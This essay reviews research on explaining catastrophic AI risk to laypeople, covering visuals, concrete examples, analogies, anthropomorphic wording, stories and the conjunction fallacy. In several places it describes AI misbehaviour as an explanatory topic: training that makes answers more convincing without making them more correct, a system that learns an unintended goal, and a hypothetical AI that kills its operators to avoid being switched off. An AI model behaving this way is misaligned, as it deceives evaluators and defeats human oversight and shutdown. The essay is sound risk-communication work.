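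If realism helps with some tasks, a person who prefers it is not necessarily naive. The mistake is to assume that realism will help without considering what the viewer has to do. Stevens and Carlson make a similar point in *Is simpler always better?* about judging directions and positions, where extra detail sometimes helps people and sometimes overloads them. The map studies also suggest that naive realism is less common than one might expect from the theory. Hegarty's students usually did not favour the realistic-looking maps, and most of Chong's participants believed they were faster with the flat map.

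Skulmowski's findings give only limited support to a lifelike film about AI risk, because such a film is usually meant to help viewers explain why a system might pursue a goal that nobody intended, not recognise a particular machine by sight. But realism could be useful as a signal. An animator could keep most of a scene plain and draw only the important event in detail, such as a company connecting the system to its bank accounts.

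### Video compared with text

An experiment in international relations compared AI-generated video with text. Researchers in that field often ask people to read a vignette, a short description of an imaginary crisis, and then say what their government should do. Video might make the crisis feel more real. The experiment first appeared as a preprint in July 2026, titled *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026). A new version appeared in September with a less hopeful title, *Let’s Get Reel* (2026). Neither version had passed peer review when it was posted.

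The experiment compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the same kind of long text without images, and a short vignette. The researchers had recorded their plans in advance and expected the video to have the strongest effects on people's emotions and policy preferences, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text without images and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions did better than the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness.

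Text with images therefore seems to have done best, though its lead over video was small. The difference between long and short versions was clearer. Someone who compared only the video with the short vignette would have concluded that video works, even though a longer text might have had just as strong an effect. The Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of videos and articles about AI has a similar weakness.

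The result weakens the common argument that realistic videos are worth making because they move people more, even if they teach them less. The experiment did not measure comprehension.

### What a picture of AI can show

None of these experiments used pictures of AI, so applying their findings to catastrophic AI risk requires an inference. Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, distinguishes iconic from relational displays, which helps to show where the findings apply and where they don't. An iconic display represents something that has a shape and a place in space, such as a machine or a road network. A relational display uses position and colour to represent things with no visible form, such as the structure of a sentence or the link between education and income.

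A diagram of the heart is iconic, meaning that it looks like what it represents. Even a very simple one can be right or wrong about where the valves are, and an illustrator can make it more realistic by adding tissue and blood vessels. The important parts of the argument that people could lose control of AI cannot be drawn this way, because a goal has no shape or colour, and a photograph of the computers used for training does not show what the system is learning.

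An illustrator who makes a picture of AI risk more lifelike has to add the detail to something other than the risk itself, usually a setting such as a server room or a character such as a robot. That detail may add no accurate information about AI, whereas realistic detail in a picture of the heart at least adds accurate information about the heart, even if a beginner does not need it. This is a reason to expect realistic pictures to do worse for AI risk than they did for the heart or for cells, though no experiment has confirmed it.

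A picture of a robot may also do more harm than an ordinary seductive detail. The story of the church in Rwanda is irrelevant to how lightning forms, but it does not give students a false theory of lightning. A robot with red eyes could reinforce the idea of a vengeful machine, even if the narrator states the argument correctly.

Some parts of the argument concern visible behaviour. A completely realistic screen recording can show the agent that learned to go to the coin's old position, but viewers would still have to infer its goal. An agent that walks past a coin might have failed to see it, or might never have been looking for coins. The recording is ambiguous in the same way as a shaded shape that could be a bump or a hollow.

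A schematic picture can rule out one of those explanations. It could place two plans of the same level side by side. In the first, the coin is at the far end and the agent's path leads there. In the second, the coin has moved but the path still leads to the far end. A viewer can then see that the agent went to the same place even though the coin had moved. The navy's table of changes similarly showed people what had changed instead of leaving them to notice it.

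Another useful diagram could use overlapping circles, which Hegarty gives as an example of a picture that makes a logical relationship easier to see. One circle would stand for answers that convince human evaluators and the other for correct answers. The part of the first circle outside the second would contain convincing but wrong answers. The illustrator could enlarge the first circle but keep the overlap the same size to represent the experiment in which feedback made AI systems more persuasive without making them correct more often, a result that a lifelike picture of an evaluator at a desk could not show.

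The following table applies the same reasoning to several parts of the argument. The pictures are suggestions, not formats that anyone has tested.

| Part of the argument | What a lifelike picture could show | What a schematic picture could show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reward an imperfect stand-in | People marking answers at a screen | Overlapping circles for convincing and correct answers |
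| The system learns a different goal | An agent walking past a coin | Its paths before and after the coin moves |
| People give the system access | An employee connecting it to a bank account | Lines from the system to everything it can operate |
| People lose control | An empty control room | A timeline marking the last point at which people could stop the system |

Realistic pictures best suit the part of the argument about access, because bank accounts, laboratories and power stations exist outside the system and viewers can recognise them. They may also suit misuse. Officials learning to recognise forged video, for example, need to see convincing forgeries. Skulmowski's rule would favour realism here, because the officials have to use visual details to do the task.

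Diagrams can also mislead. Hegarty warns that readers may misunderstand a display if they do not know its conventions. A newcomer might read an arrow from "unintended goal" to "loss of control" as meaning "causes", "comes before" or "always leads to". Every arrow also looks equally certain, although experts disagree much more about some steps than others. An illustrator could use dashed arrows for the disputed steps, but would then have to explain the dashes.

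An illustration can combine the realism of a photograph with the simplicity of a flow chart. Smallman and St. John recommend caricature, which keeps the features people need for the task and removes the rest. They also tested icons that combined the familiar look of an aircraft with the clarity of a military symbol, and report that these did extremely well on both performance and preference. A film about AI risk could similarly show a recognisable office, freeze the picture when an employee grants an AI system access, and draw a line from the system to what it can now control.

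Researchers could find out whether any of this works for AI risk by pairing one narration with different pictures. One group would hear only the narration, while others would also see lifelike scenes, diagrams, or lifelike scenes with diagrams drawn over them. The videos should be equally long, since length may have mattered more than realism in the international relations experiment. The test should include questions in words as well as pictures, because a diagram-only test would favour people who had learned from diagrams.

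## Concrete examples, analogies and abstract principles

An explainer can describe a particular case, such as the agent that went to the coin's old position, or state a principle, such as "an AI system may learn a goal that its developers did not intend". People usually grasp a case more easily, but they may tie the principle to the details of the case and fail to apply it elsewhere.

A poster for the campaign group Pause AI tried to explain the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do many. It showed a narrow system learning chess by playing it, and an AGI inventing a chess program to use as a tool. One reader said the poster made an AGI look like an AI that makes chess AIs. The reader had followed the example but picked up an incidental detail instead of the point.

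### Simulations that changed halfway

In *The transfer of scientific principles using concrete and idealized simulations*, Goldstone and Son (2005) studied this trade-off in two experiments. Participants used a computer simulation of a complex adaptive system, in which many simple parts interact to produce an overall pattern. They then used a second simulation that followed the same principle, so that the researchers could see how much they carried over from the first.

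In the first simulation, the parts looked concrete throughout, looked idealised throughout, or switched from one to the other halfway. For example, a recognisable ant might become a dot. People transferred the principle better when the appearance switched, and best when it went from concrete to idealised. Goldstone and Son suggest that the concrete version gives people something they can interpret, and the idealised version then helps them separate the principle from its original setting.

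*The transfer of abstract principles governing complex adaptive systems* (Goldstone and Sakamoto, 2003) had reported the same trade-off earlier. People understood a simulation better with concrete graphics, but those who had performed poorly transferred more from the idealised version. If explanations of AI risk work the same way, vivid details may do the most harm to people already struggling to follow.

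Stories, like graphics, can have this effect. *The Cognitive Costs of Context* (2015) reports two classroom experiments, one with undergraduates and one with middle-school pupils. All the students received the same relevant content, but some received it in a richer context. Those students did worse at transferring what they had learned to new situations. Every version had some context, though, and the researchers did not recommend dropping concrete examples. They thought that students given no meaningful context would have struggled both to learn the ideas and to transfer them.

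Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, repeated an earlier experiment in which people studied definitions of psychological concepts with or without concrete examples, and again found that the examples helped. It is therefore probably a mistake to define "loss of control" without giving an example. It is harder to say how much detail the example should have.

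### Cups and symbols

The best-known argument for abstract examples comes from a mathematics experiment that Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler published in *Science* in 2008. Undergraduates learned a rule for combining three things. Combining any two of them gives one of the same three, just as adding hours on a three-hour clock gives one of its three hours.

Some students learned the rule with arbitrary shapes, such as a flag and a circle. Others learned it with measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full, and worked out how much liquid was left over after combining cups. Two-thirds plus two-thirds, for example, fills one cup and leaves one-third. Both groups learned their version about equally well. The students then had to apply the rule to what the researchers called a children's game from another country, which used objects such as a vase and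 a ladybug. Students who had learned with shapes scored 76%, and those who had learned with cups scored 44%.

Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) reports that students who saw two or three concrete examples did no better than chance on the game. Neither did 20 students who saw two examples and an explanation of how they were alike. Another 20 students had to compare two examples themselves and write down the similarities. About 44% of them then did well on the game, while the rest did no better than chance.

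The result attracted press coverage and many objections. De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, suspected that the final test favoured the students who had learned with shapes, because the test, a game with arbitrary objects, was itself abstract. They repeated the experiment with Belgian students and added a concrete test about pizza divided into thirds. Students who had learned with shapes again did better on the game, but those who had learned with cups did better on the pizza test.

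Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2019), found a more basic problem with the original cups. One-third of a cup plus two-thirds made a full cup, as in everyday arithmetic. But the rule also needs one of the three elements to work like zero, leaving anything it combines with unchanged. The full cup had this role, so students had to accept that two full cups combine to make one. Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one. They also described every version as a children's game, because the original cups had come with a less natural story about a detergent company.

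| Study | Students learned with | Learning test | Abstract transfer test | Concrete transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski, 2008 | Shapes | 80% | 76% | None |
| Kaminski, 2008 | Cups | 76% | 44% | None |
| De Bock, 2011 | Shapes | 64–71% | 75% | 73% |
| De Bock, 2011 | Cups | 76–77% | 50% | 84% |
| Trninic, 2019 | Shapes | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Trninic, 2019 | Revised cups | 95% | 73% | 95% |

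Students learned the rule far better with the revised cups than with shapes, and the gap on the abstract transfer test was no longer significant. Scores were also higher with the cups (78% against 70%) on a fourth test, which used ordinary numbers and a larger version of the rule, but that difference was significant only after the researchers removed outliers. The comparison covers only 76 students. The researchers also made several changes at once, so they cannot say which one mattered.

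They also criticise both earlier teams for excluding students who scored below chance on the learning test. In the 2019 experiment, only students in the shapes group scored that low, so excluding them would have made learning with shapes look better than it was.

An AI risk explainer can easily make a version of the full-cup mistake. For example, it might use the coin agent to illustrate the principle that systems may raise their score without doing the task. But the agent had learned the wrong thing from its training; it had not found a way to raise its score. Readers would learn a memorable case but connect it to the wrong principle. A producer should therefore check that the details of a case fit the principle before worrying about whether the case is too concrete.

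### Moving from concrete to abstract

Starting with a case and then removing its details is called concreteness fading. Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues (2014), in *Concreteness fading in mathematics and science instruction*, reviewed the arguments for concrete and abstract materials and recommended combining them in this order, with an explicit and gradual transition. The idea goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who proposed three stages in the 1960s. As *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence* describes them, learners first handle physical objects, then see pictures of them, and finally use symbols such as words or numbers.

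A trial with children published the next year supported the recommendation. According to Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning*, children given only abstract materials did worse on early practice problems, and those given only concrete materials got the lowest raw scores on the transfer test. Children whose materials faded from concrete to abstract did well on both.

Other results are less favourable. In the last of Kaminski's experiments, among 40 students, those who saw a concrete example followed by symbols did worse than those who saw only symbols. In two experiments in *Teaching with concrete and abstract visual representations* (2011), students who learned from abstract pictures were better at applying what they had learned to new problems than students who learned from concrete ones. In one of these experiments, they also did better than a group that apparently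 moved from concrete pictures to abstract ones. Seeing both kinds together seemed to help students.

*How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* reports a more recent trial in which a simulation with concrete tokens helped students understand what was happening as they worked. But their transfer scores afterwards were no better than those of students who had used ordinary histograms. *One Instructional Sequence Fits all?* (2021) questions whether concreteness fading suits mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology equally well.

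Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as fading. A concrete example followed by unrelated-looking symbols is in the right order, but learners may not see how the two correspond. Fyfe and colleagues recommend an explicit, gradual transition. For AI risk, that would mean pointing out which part of the example each part of the principle refers to, instead of telling a story and then stating a moral. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI risk, so the evidence for it comes from mathematics and science lessons, where results are mixed.

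### Adapting the ideas as well as the words

A 2024 forum essay on explaining AI risk to laypeople argues that simplifying the vocabulary, where people often start, is not enough, because a newcomer may know every word in a sentence and still lack the ideas that connect them. It also warns against keeping distracting details, as the chess poster did, and against compressing a text until it no longer sounds like a person talking.

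Its first example is one of AI Impacts' ten arguments, in which a single premise introduces several unfamiliar ideas at once. The essay's rewrite, slightly condensed, spreads them out:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems it depends on.
2. They create today's AI systems by machine learning, in which the computer learns to produce certain outputs without anyone telling it how. People often have no idea why an AI behaves as it does.
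3. A system that nobody understands could easily behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways.
4. If the system is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

The new second step states that nobody writes out the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line, which AI researchers take for granted but newcomers may not know. The last step is weaker because it does not explain how unwanted behaviour would become catastrophic, or why people would not just switch the system off. A reader could fully understand the rewrite and still be unable to explain loss of control.

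Readers disagreed even about the wording. One thought "outputs" was programmers' jargon and preferred a version written by the AI model Claude, in which developers tweak random systems until they do what people want. Another replied that "output" is an ordinary word, and that a sentence made of short, common words can still be baffling. A drama teacher guessed that only about ten of the hundred people he regularly meets could understand the essay's examples in 20 seconds.

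The essay's author admits that the advice rests on instinct and on conversations with people less involved in the subject, and that the messages were never rigorously compared. A year later, the author still stood by the advice but had heard from only one person using it and did not know whether it had worked. The essay cites the AI Impacts poll as a sign that the original argument did badly, but that poll did not test comprehension.

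The author often imagines asking readers to summarise what they have learned, and considers what they would have to say to show that they had understood. A producer could turn this into a good test by asking real readers.

### What the orangutan analogy teaches

An analogy is a concrete case from another subject. In another of its arguments, AI Impacts compares AI with a second intelligent species. It points out that an orangutan can control some juice with a stick while humans control the orangutan, and asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The 2024 essay calls this phrasing strange and rewrites the analogy with chimpanzees, which are stronger and more agile than people but end up in zoos. It asks whether chimpanzees are better off for sharing the world with a more intelligent species.

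One commenter preferred the original question because it makes readers think of themselves as the inventors. Another objected that orangutans did not invent humans, and that evolution differs so much from AI development that the comparison is no evidence about AI. This is a good objection if the analogy is meant to show that AI will take over, but it is too strong if the analogy is only meant to show that intelligence can matter more than strength.

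| What happened with humans and orangutans | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| Humans control the orangutans' future although orangutans are stronger | Yes, if AI systems become better than people at planning and at getting what they need |
| Humans clear forests for farmland without hating orangutans | Yes, because a system pursuing another goal could also do harm without malice |
| Orangutans had no say in how humans developed | No, because developers choose how to train a system, can test it, and decide what access it gets |
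| Evolution gave humans drives to survive, compete and reproduce | Not directly, because a system's goals depend on how developers train it |
| Orangutans could not foresee the danger or agree on rules | No, because people can do both, although they may fail |

Comparing AI and humans to humans and orangutans can wrongly suggest that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. A reader might reason that clever species take over, so AI, which will be a clever species, will want to take over too. This skips the step in which training produces an unintended goal, and assumes instead that AI will have an animal's drives. The analogy also makes the outcome look inevitable, since orangutans could not have stopped humans from evolving.

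The chess program Stockfish makes a useful second analogy because its weaknesses are different. Its developers gave it a goal, and it captures pieces without wanting to dominate anyone, but it has no power outside the game. Readers who compare the two analogies may notice that both involve a more capable system getting its way without malice, and that only one involves an animal's drives. Kaminski's experiments suggest that readers may need to make the comparison themselves, and that even then many will miss the point.

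### Machines, tools and companions

Calling an AI system a machine or a companion is also an analogy, and it may shape what people think the system is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three videos about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools suited to certain tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, with graphics in a similar style.

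In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what degree language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
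| Emotional, a group that includes having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first three ratings but not the fourth. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The machine and tool videos did not change beliefs about mental capacities, but they had other effects. For example, viewers of both felt more confident about using language models than people who saw no video.

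People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities (4.95 against 4.47), regardless of the video's content. The newcomers at the Harvard event on AI risk also became more confident, but this result makes that even weaker evidence that they understood the argument.

The researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. Participants also answered factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious AI system, half of which contradicted themselves. The video did not significantly change how often people agreed with the system overall, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% across all groups.

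For explainers of AI risk, the low ratings matter as much as the differences between videos. In the two studies combined, people rated language models only about 2 out of 7 on a set of five capacities that included intentions, free will and self-awareness. A newcomer who hears that an AI "wants" something may therefore dismiss the argument, sure that software wants nothing. If the explainer convinces them that the AI has desires, they may wrongly think the argument depends on consciousness. Defining "goal" as the result a system's actions tend to bring about might avoid both problems, but neither study tested that wording or asked about future systems.

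### When the text says that AI "thinks"

In the companion video, a whole section presented language models as social partners. Changing individual words seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary text with anthropomorphic text, which attributes human abilities to a system. They edited excerpts from published articles about language models and recommendation systems (such as those that suggest films) to make two versions of each. In one excerpt, the anthropomorphic version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the ordinary version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

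Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans each read one packet of seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. The analysis included 815 of them. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people risk losing control, whether AI will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined both kinds of AI, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they found weak evidence that wording affected how people expected AI to compare with human teachers, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive. They warn that small effects could still build up as people encounter such language repeatedly.

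A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risks. Its 97 readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results for society were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not, and those for safety testing about 37 times more likely (these ratios are Bayes factors). The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about losing control, the risk many explainers most want to convey. Readers answered different questions about control before and after reading, always in the same order, which makes a change harder to detect. The packet also had no control group, so demand effects could explain part of the change.

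The study included a short reading test after each article, but used it only to exclude people who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. The exclusions offer a little evidence about comprehension. Among readers of the packets on language models, 38 of 200 failed with the plain version and 25 of 200 with the anthropomorphic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For recommendation systems, the numbers were 10 and 9. So plain wording did not obviously make the articles easier to understand, and it may have made the language model packet slightly harder.

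Saying that an AI system "decides" something therefore probably does not change many readers' opinions. The study did not measure whether readers thought the system was conscious or malicious, so such words could still encourage that mistake.

### A worked sequence

The following sequence uses concreteness fading to explain that a system can raise its score without doing the task. It starts with the experiment on human evaluators that Bengio and colleagues describe in their international report. No one has tested the sequence, and the numbers in the second step are invented.

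1. *A documented case.* Researchers trained AI systems using people's judgements of their answers. The systems became better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but they did not give correct answers more often.
2. *A stripped-down version.* A system answers 100 questions, and its score is the number of answers that a judge accepts. Before training, 60 answers are correct and the judge accepts 70. After training, 60 are still correct but the judge accepts 85. The score has risen by 15 and the number of correct answers by zero.
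3. *The general rule.* Training a system to raise a score teaches it whatever raises the score. If something other than doing the task also raises the score, the system may learn that instead.

The second step keeps only the features that the rule needs. The explainer should say that the judge's acceptances correspond to the score and the correct answers to the task. To prevent a likely misconception, the explainer should add that the system need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours convincing answers whether or not they are true.

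Readers then get a transfer question: "A delivery company trains a program to reduce the number of parcels recorded as late. The number falls almost to zero, but customers wait as long as before. What may have happened?" A full answer earns two points, one for saying that the program changed what the company records, such as by marking parcels as delivered before they arrive, and one for saying that the records were only a stand-in for prompt delivery.

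A second question tests whether readers have only learned that AI cheats: "Another company trains a program in the same way. It finds shorter routes, fewer parcels are recorded as late, and customers get them sooner. Has the same thing gone wrong?" The answer is no, because the program improved its score by making deliveries faster.

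## Stories and detailed scenarios

A story adds characters, dates and motives to an argument. These details may make the argument easier to follow and remember. They may also make the events seem more likely, even though adding details can only make that exact story less likely to happen.

### What people learn from stories

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 37 articles that compared stories with informational writing such as essays and textbook passages. People understood and remembered stories better, by an average of just over half a standard deviation (g = 0.55). The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension and 0.72 for memory, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

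Mar and colleagues think stories are easier partly because they resemble everyday life, in which people pursue goals, run into obstacles and have feelings about the outcome. Readers can use what they know about people to fill in what the author leaves out. If a character's friends don't invite her to their party, readers know she will be hurt. They have much less to draw on when reading an essay about an unfamiliar subject.

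The same habit could mislead readers of a story about AI risk. If they use their knowledge of people to fill gaps in the story, they may imagine that the AI system has resentment or ambition that the author never mentioned. This is an inference from how people read other stories, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Results also varied widely around the average of 0.55. Some studies found a large advantage for stories, some found none, and a few found that people did better with essays. Mar and colleagues checked whether readers' age, the difficulty of the texts or several other features could explain the differences, but none clearly did. Three-quarters of the 33,078 participants came from two samples in one study of a school reading test.

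Studies of memory also seemed more likely to be published if they favoured stories. Mar and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished results and received two sets, with six comparisons between them. In all six, people scored higher after the expository text. In one, they got 62% on a comprehension test after exposition and 54% after a story. Six comparisons from one group of researchers can't overturn the average, but at least one of the two studies used science texts, which are closer to AI risk than most stories are.

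Another weakness is that most of the studies compared texts with different content. A story about a friendship may be easier than an essay about cells because friendship is an easier subject. Only 28% of the results came from studies that tried to match the content. In those studies, the average advantage of stories was about the same (0.57), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so the true figure could be anything from slightly negative to very large. These studies matter most to someone producing an AI risk explainer, who can change the form but not the subject.

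Wolfe and Mienko gave 90 undergraduates information about the circulatory system as either a story or an expository text (*Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*). According to scores listed by Mar and colleagues, students recalled 34% of the material after the story and 30–31% after exposition. They scored 17% on comprehension after the story and 18–20% after exposition. The story may have helped them remember slightly more, but it didn't help them understand the material.

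Mar and colleagues warn against forcing all information into narrative form. They suggest that mixed forms such as narrative journalism might combine the appeal of a story with the content of an essay. They also found only four studies that tested people after a delay, so it is unclear how long the advantage of stories lasts.

### Why an added cause makes an event seem likelier

Probability theory has a simple rule about details:

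P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them happens. Every future in which an AI system escapes human control and shuts down the power grid is also a future in which it escapes human control, so adding the shutdown to the story can't make it more probable.

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, although this cannot be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend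 relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Students made the same error about a flood. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. In both cases the longer version includes a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well the cause would explain the outcome, and that this impression influences their estimate of how likely the two are to happen together.

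Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another of their problems, police were investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Students ranked several possible findings, and 23% ranked it as more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement said that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it as more likely, although he could also have killed him for other reasons.

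Likewise, "an AI system kills its operators" might seem less likely to newcomers than "an AI system kills its operators to stop them from switching it off". Leaving out the motive to avoid the fallacy would make an explainer worse, because the motive is a step in the argument that readers need to learn. The writer can instead include it and ask readers to judge the general outcome separately.

### Is the error only about wording?

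The forecasters' estimates don't necessarily show a logical error. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Reading about an invasion of Poland may also have alerted analysts to a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case, the higher estimate may have been the more sensible one, and the other group's mistake was failing to think of that route.

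That explanation doesn't work for the best-known example, in which the same people compared both statements. They read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

These students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the narrower description as more likely. When they asked people to bet on one of the statements, 56% chose the narrower one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version that asked for ratings. The researchers found similar errors among physicians predicting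 symptoms and students betting real money on dice.

Other changes in wording made far more difference. The results below come from questions about a health survey of men in British Columbia. People made the error if they gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

| What the researchers asked for | People who made the error |
|---|---|
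| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, including the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that this kind of rewording can make many such biases disappear. Collins, reviewing the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. The table partly supports both sides. Counting cases removed most of the errors, but one person in nine still made the mistake with the most helpful wording. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed the problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make such mistakes in everyday life.

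Readers of a scenario may not think about how many of the possible futures would match it unless the writer helps them. A novel or film about AI takeover normally presents one future and doesn't remind readers of the others.

Long before he co-wrote the Sable story, Eliezer Yudkowsky advised readers to be wary of the word "and". In *Burdensome Details* he says that the forecasters should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four for the extra event. That figure makes sense for their example, since 0.47% is about 3.4 times 0.14%, but it would be far too large a cut for every detail. If a company in a story trains a powerful AI system, adding that it uses a large data centre barely lowers the story's probability, because the company could hardly train the system any other way.

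### Lists of possibilities and imagined outcomes

A writer can also add detail by listing several ways something could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people give an event a higher probability when the description breaks it into parts, which they call unpacking. For example, people asked about death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" give a higher figure than people asked about death from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

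People might take the longer list as a hint that the researcher thinks those causes are important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unpacking is consistent with the rule about conjunctions because the routes it lists are joined by "or", not "and". Each extra route can add to the total probability, so a reader who had forgotten some routes may become more accurate by raising their estimate. But estimates can also rise when the list adds no new information.

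People also lower their estimate of an event when they see the alternatives to it listed separately. An explainer that lists five kinds of AI catastrophe and then mentions "a good outcome" will probably produce higher estimates of the risk than one that also lists five ways to avoid catastrophe, such as technical limits, effective regulation or better training methods. Both could be accurate. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents several scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, AI reaches a technical plateau and settles into useful but narrow applications, which gives readers at least one detailed alternative to the alarming futures.

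Imagining an outcome may also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to explain the result as well made little difference to their predictions, so imagining it had an effect even when they weren't asked to work out how it might happen.

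In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. So the effect may depend on what people are asked to predict. Film viewers have less to imagine for themselves, which might make the effect stronger or weaker, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

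### One long story or many short routes

Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

Now suppose that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is one minus the chance that none does:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

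The two are almost equally likely, but the story will probably seem likelier. People find it believable because each step is likely, and they easily dismiss the ten routes because each one is very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, which people expect to succeed because each step should work, although it can fail in many unlikely ways.

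A detailed AI scenario can lead readers to believe the exact story too readily, or to reject the entire risk because one step seems ridiculous. A viewer who thinks that no AI system could engineer the disease in the Sable film has a reason to reject that story, but not to dismiss the risks from cyberattacks or from people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

How much the rejection should matter depends on which step the reader rejects. The ten routes above were independent, but many routes to loss of control share a step, such as an AI system acquiring an unintended goal. Suppose this step has a 20% chance of happening and, if it does, each of ten routes has an independent 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 13%.

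| Invented case | Total chance | After the reader rules something out |
|---|---|---|
| One story with eight steps | 17% | 0% for that story if any step is impossible |
| Ten independent routes | 18% | 17% if one route is impossible |
| Ten routes that share a first step | 13% | 12% if one route is impossible, 0% if the shared step is |

It is hard to tell from a single story which steps are essential to the argument and which are only there for the story, so a good scenario would make this clear. A sceptic who rejects a step shared by every route to catastrophe has a serious objection, whereas one who rejects a detail such as an engineered disease has ruled out only one route.

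### *AI 2027* as an explainer

The AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but stopped at 2026. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, and he left in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date on the earlier scenario might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent.

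*AI 2027* presents a dated sequence of events on a web page, beside a dashboard of statistics that update as the reader scrolls. The team drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. The scenario has two endings, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Futures Project*. In one, international competition leads to a catastrophic loss of human control, and in the other, coordinated action slows development and averts the disaster.

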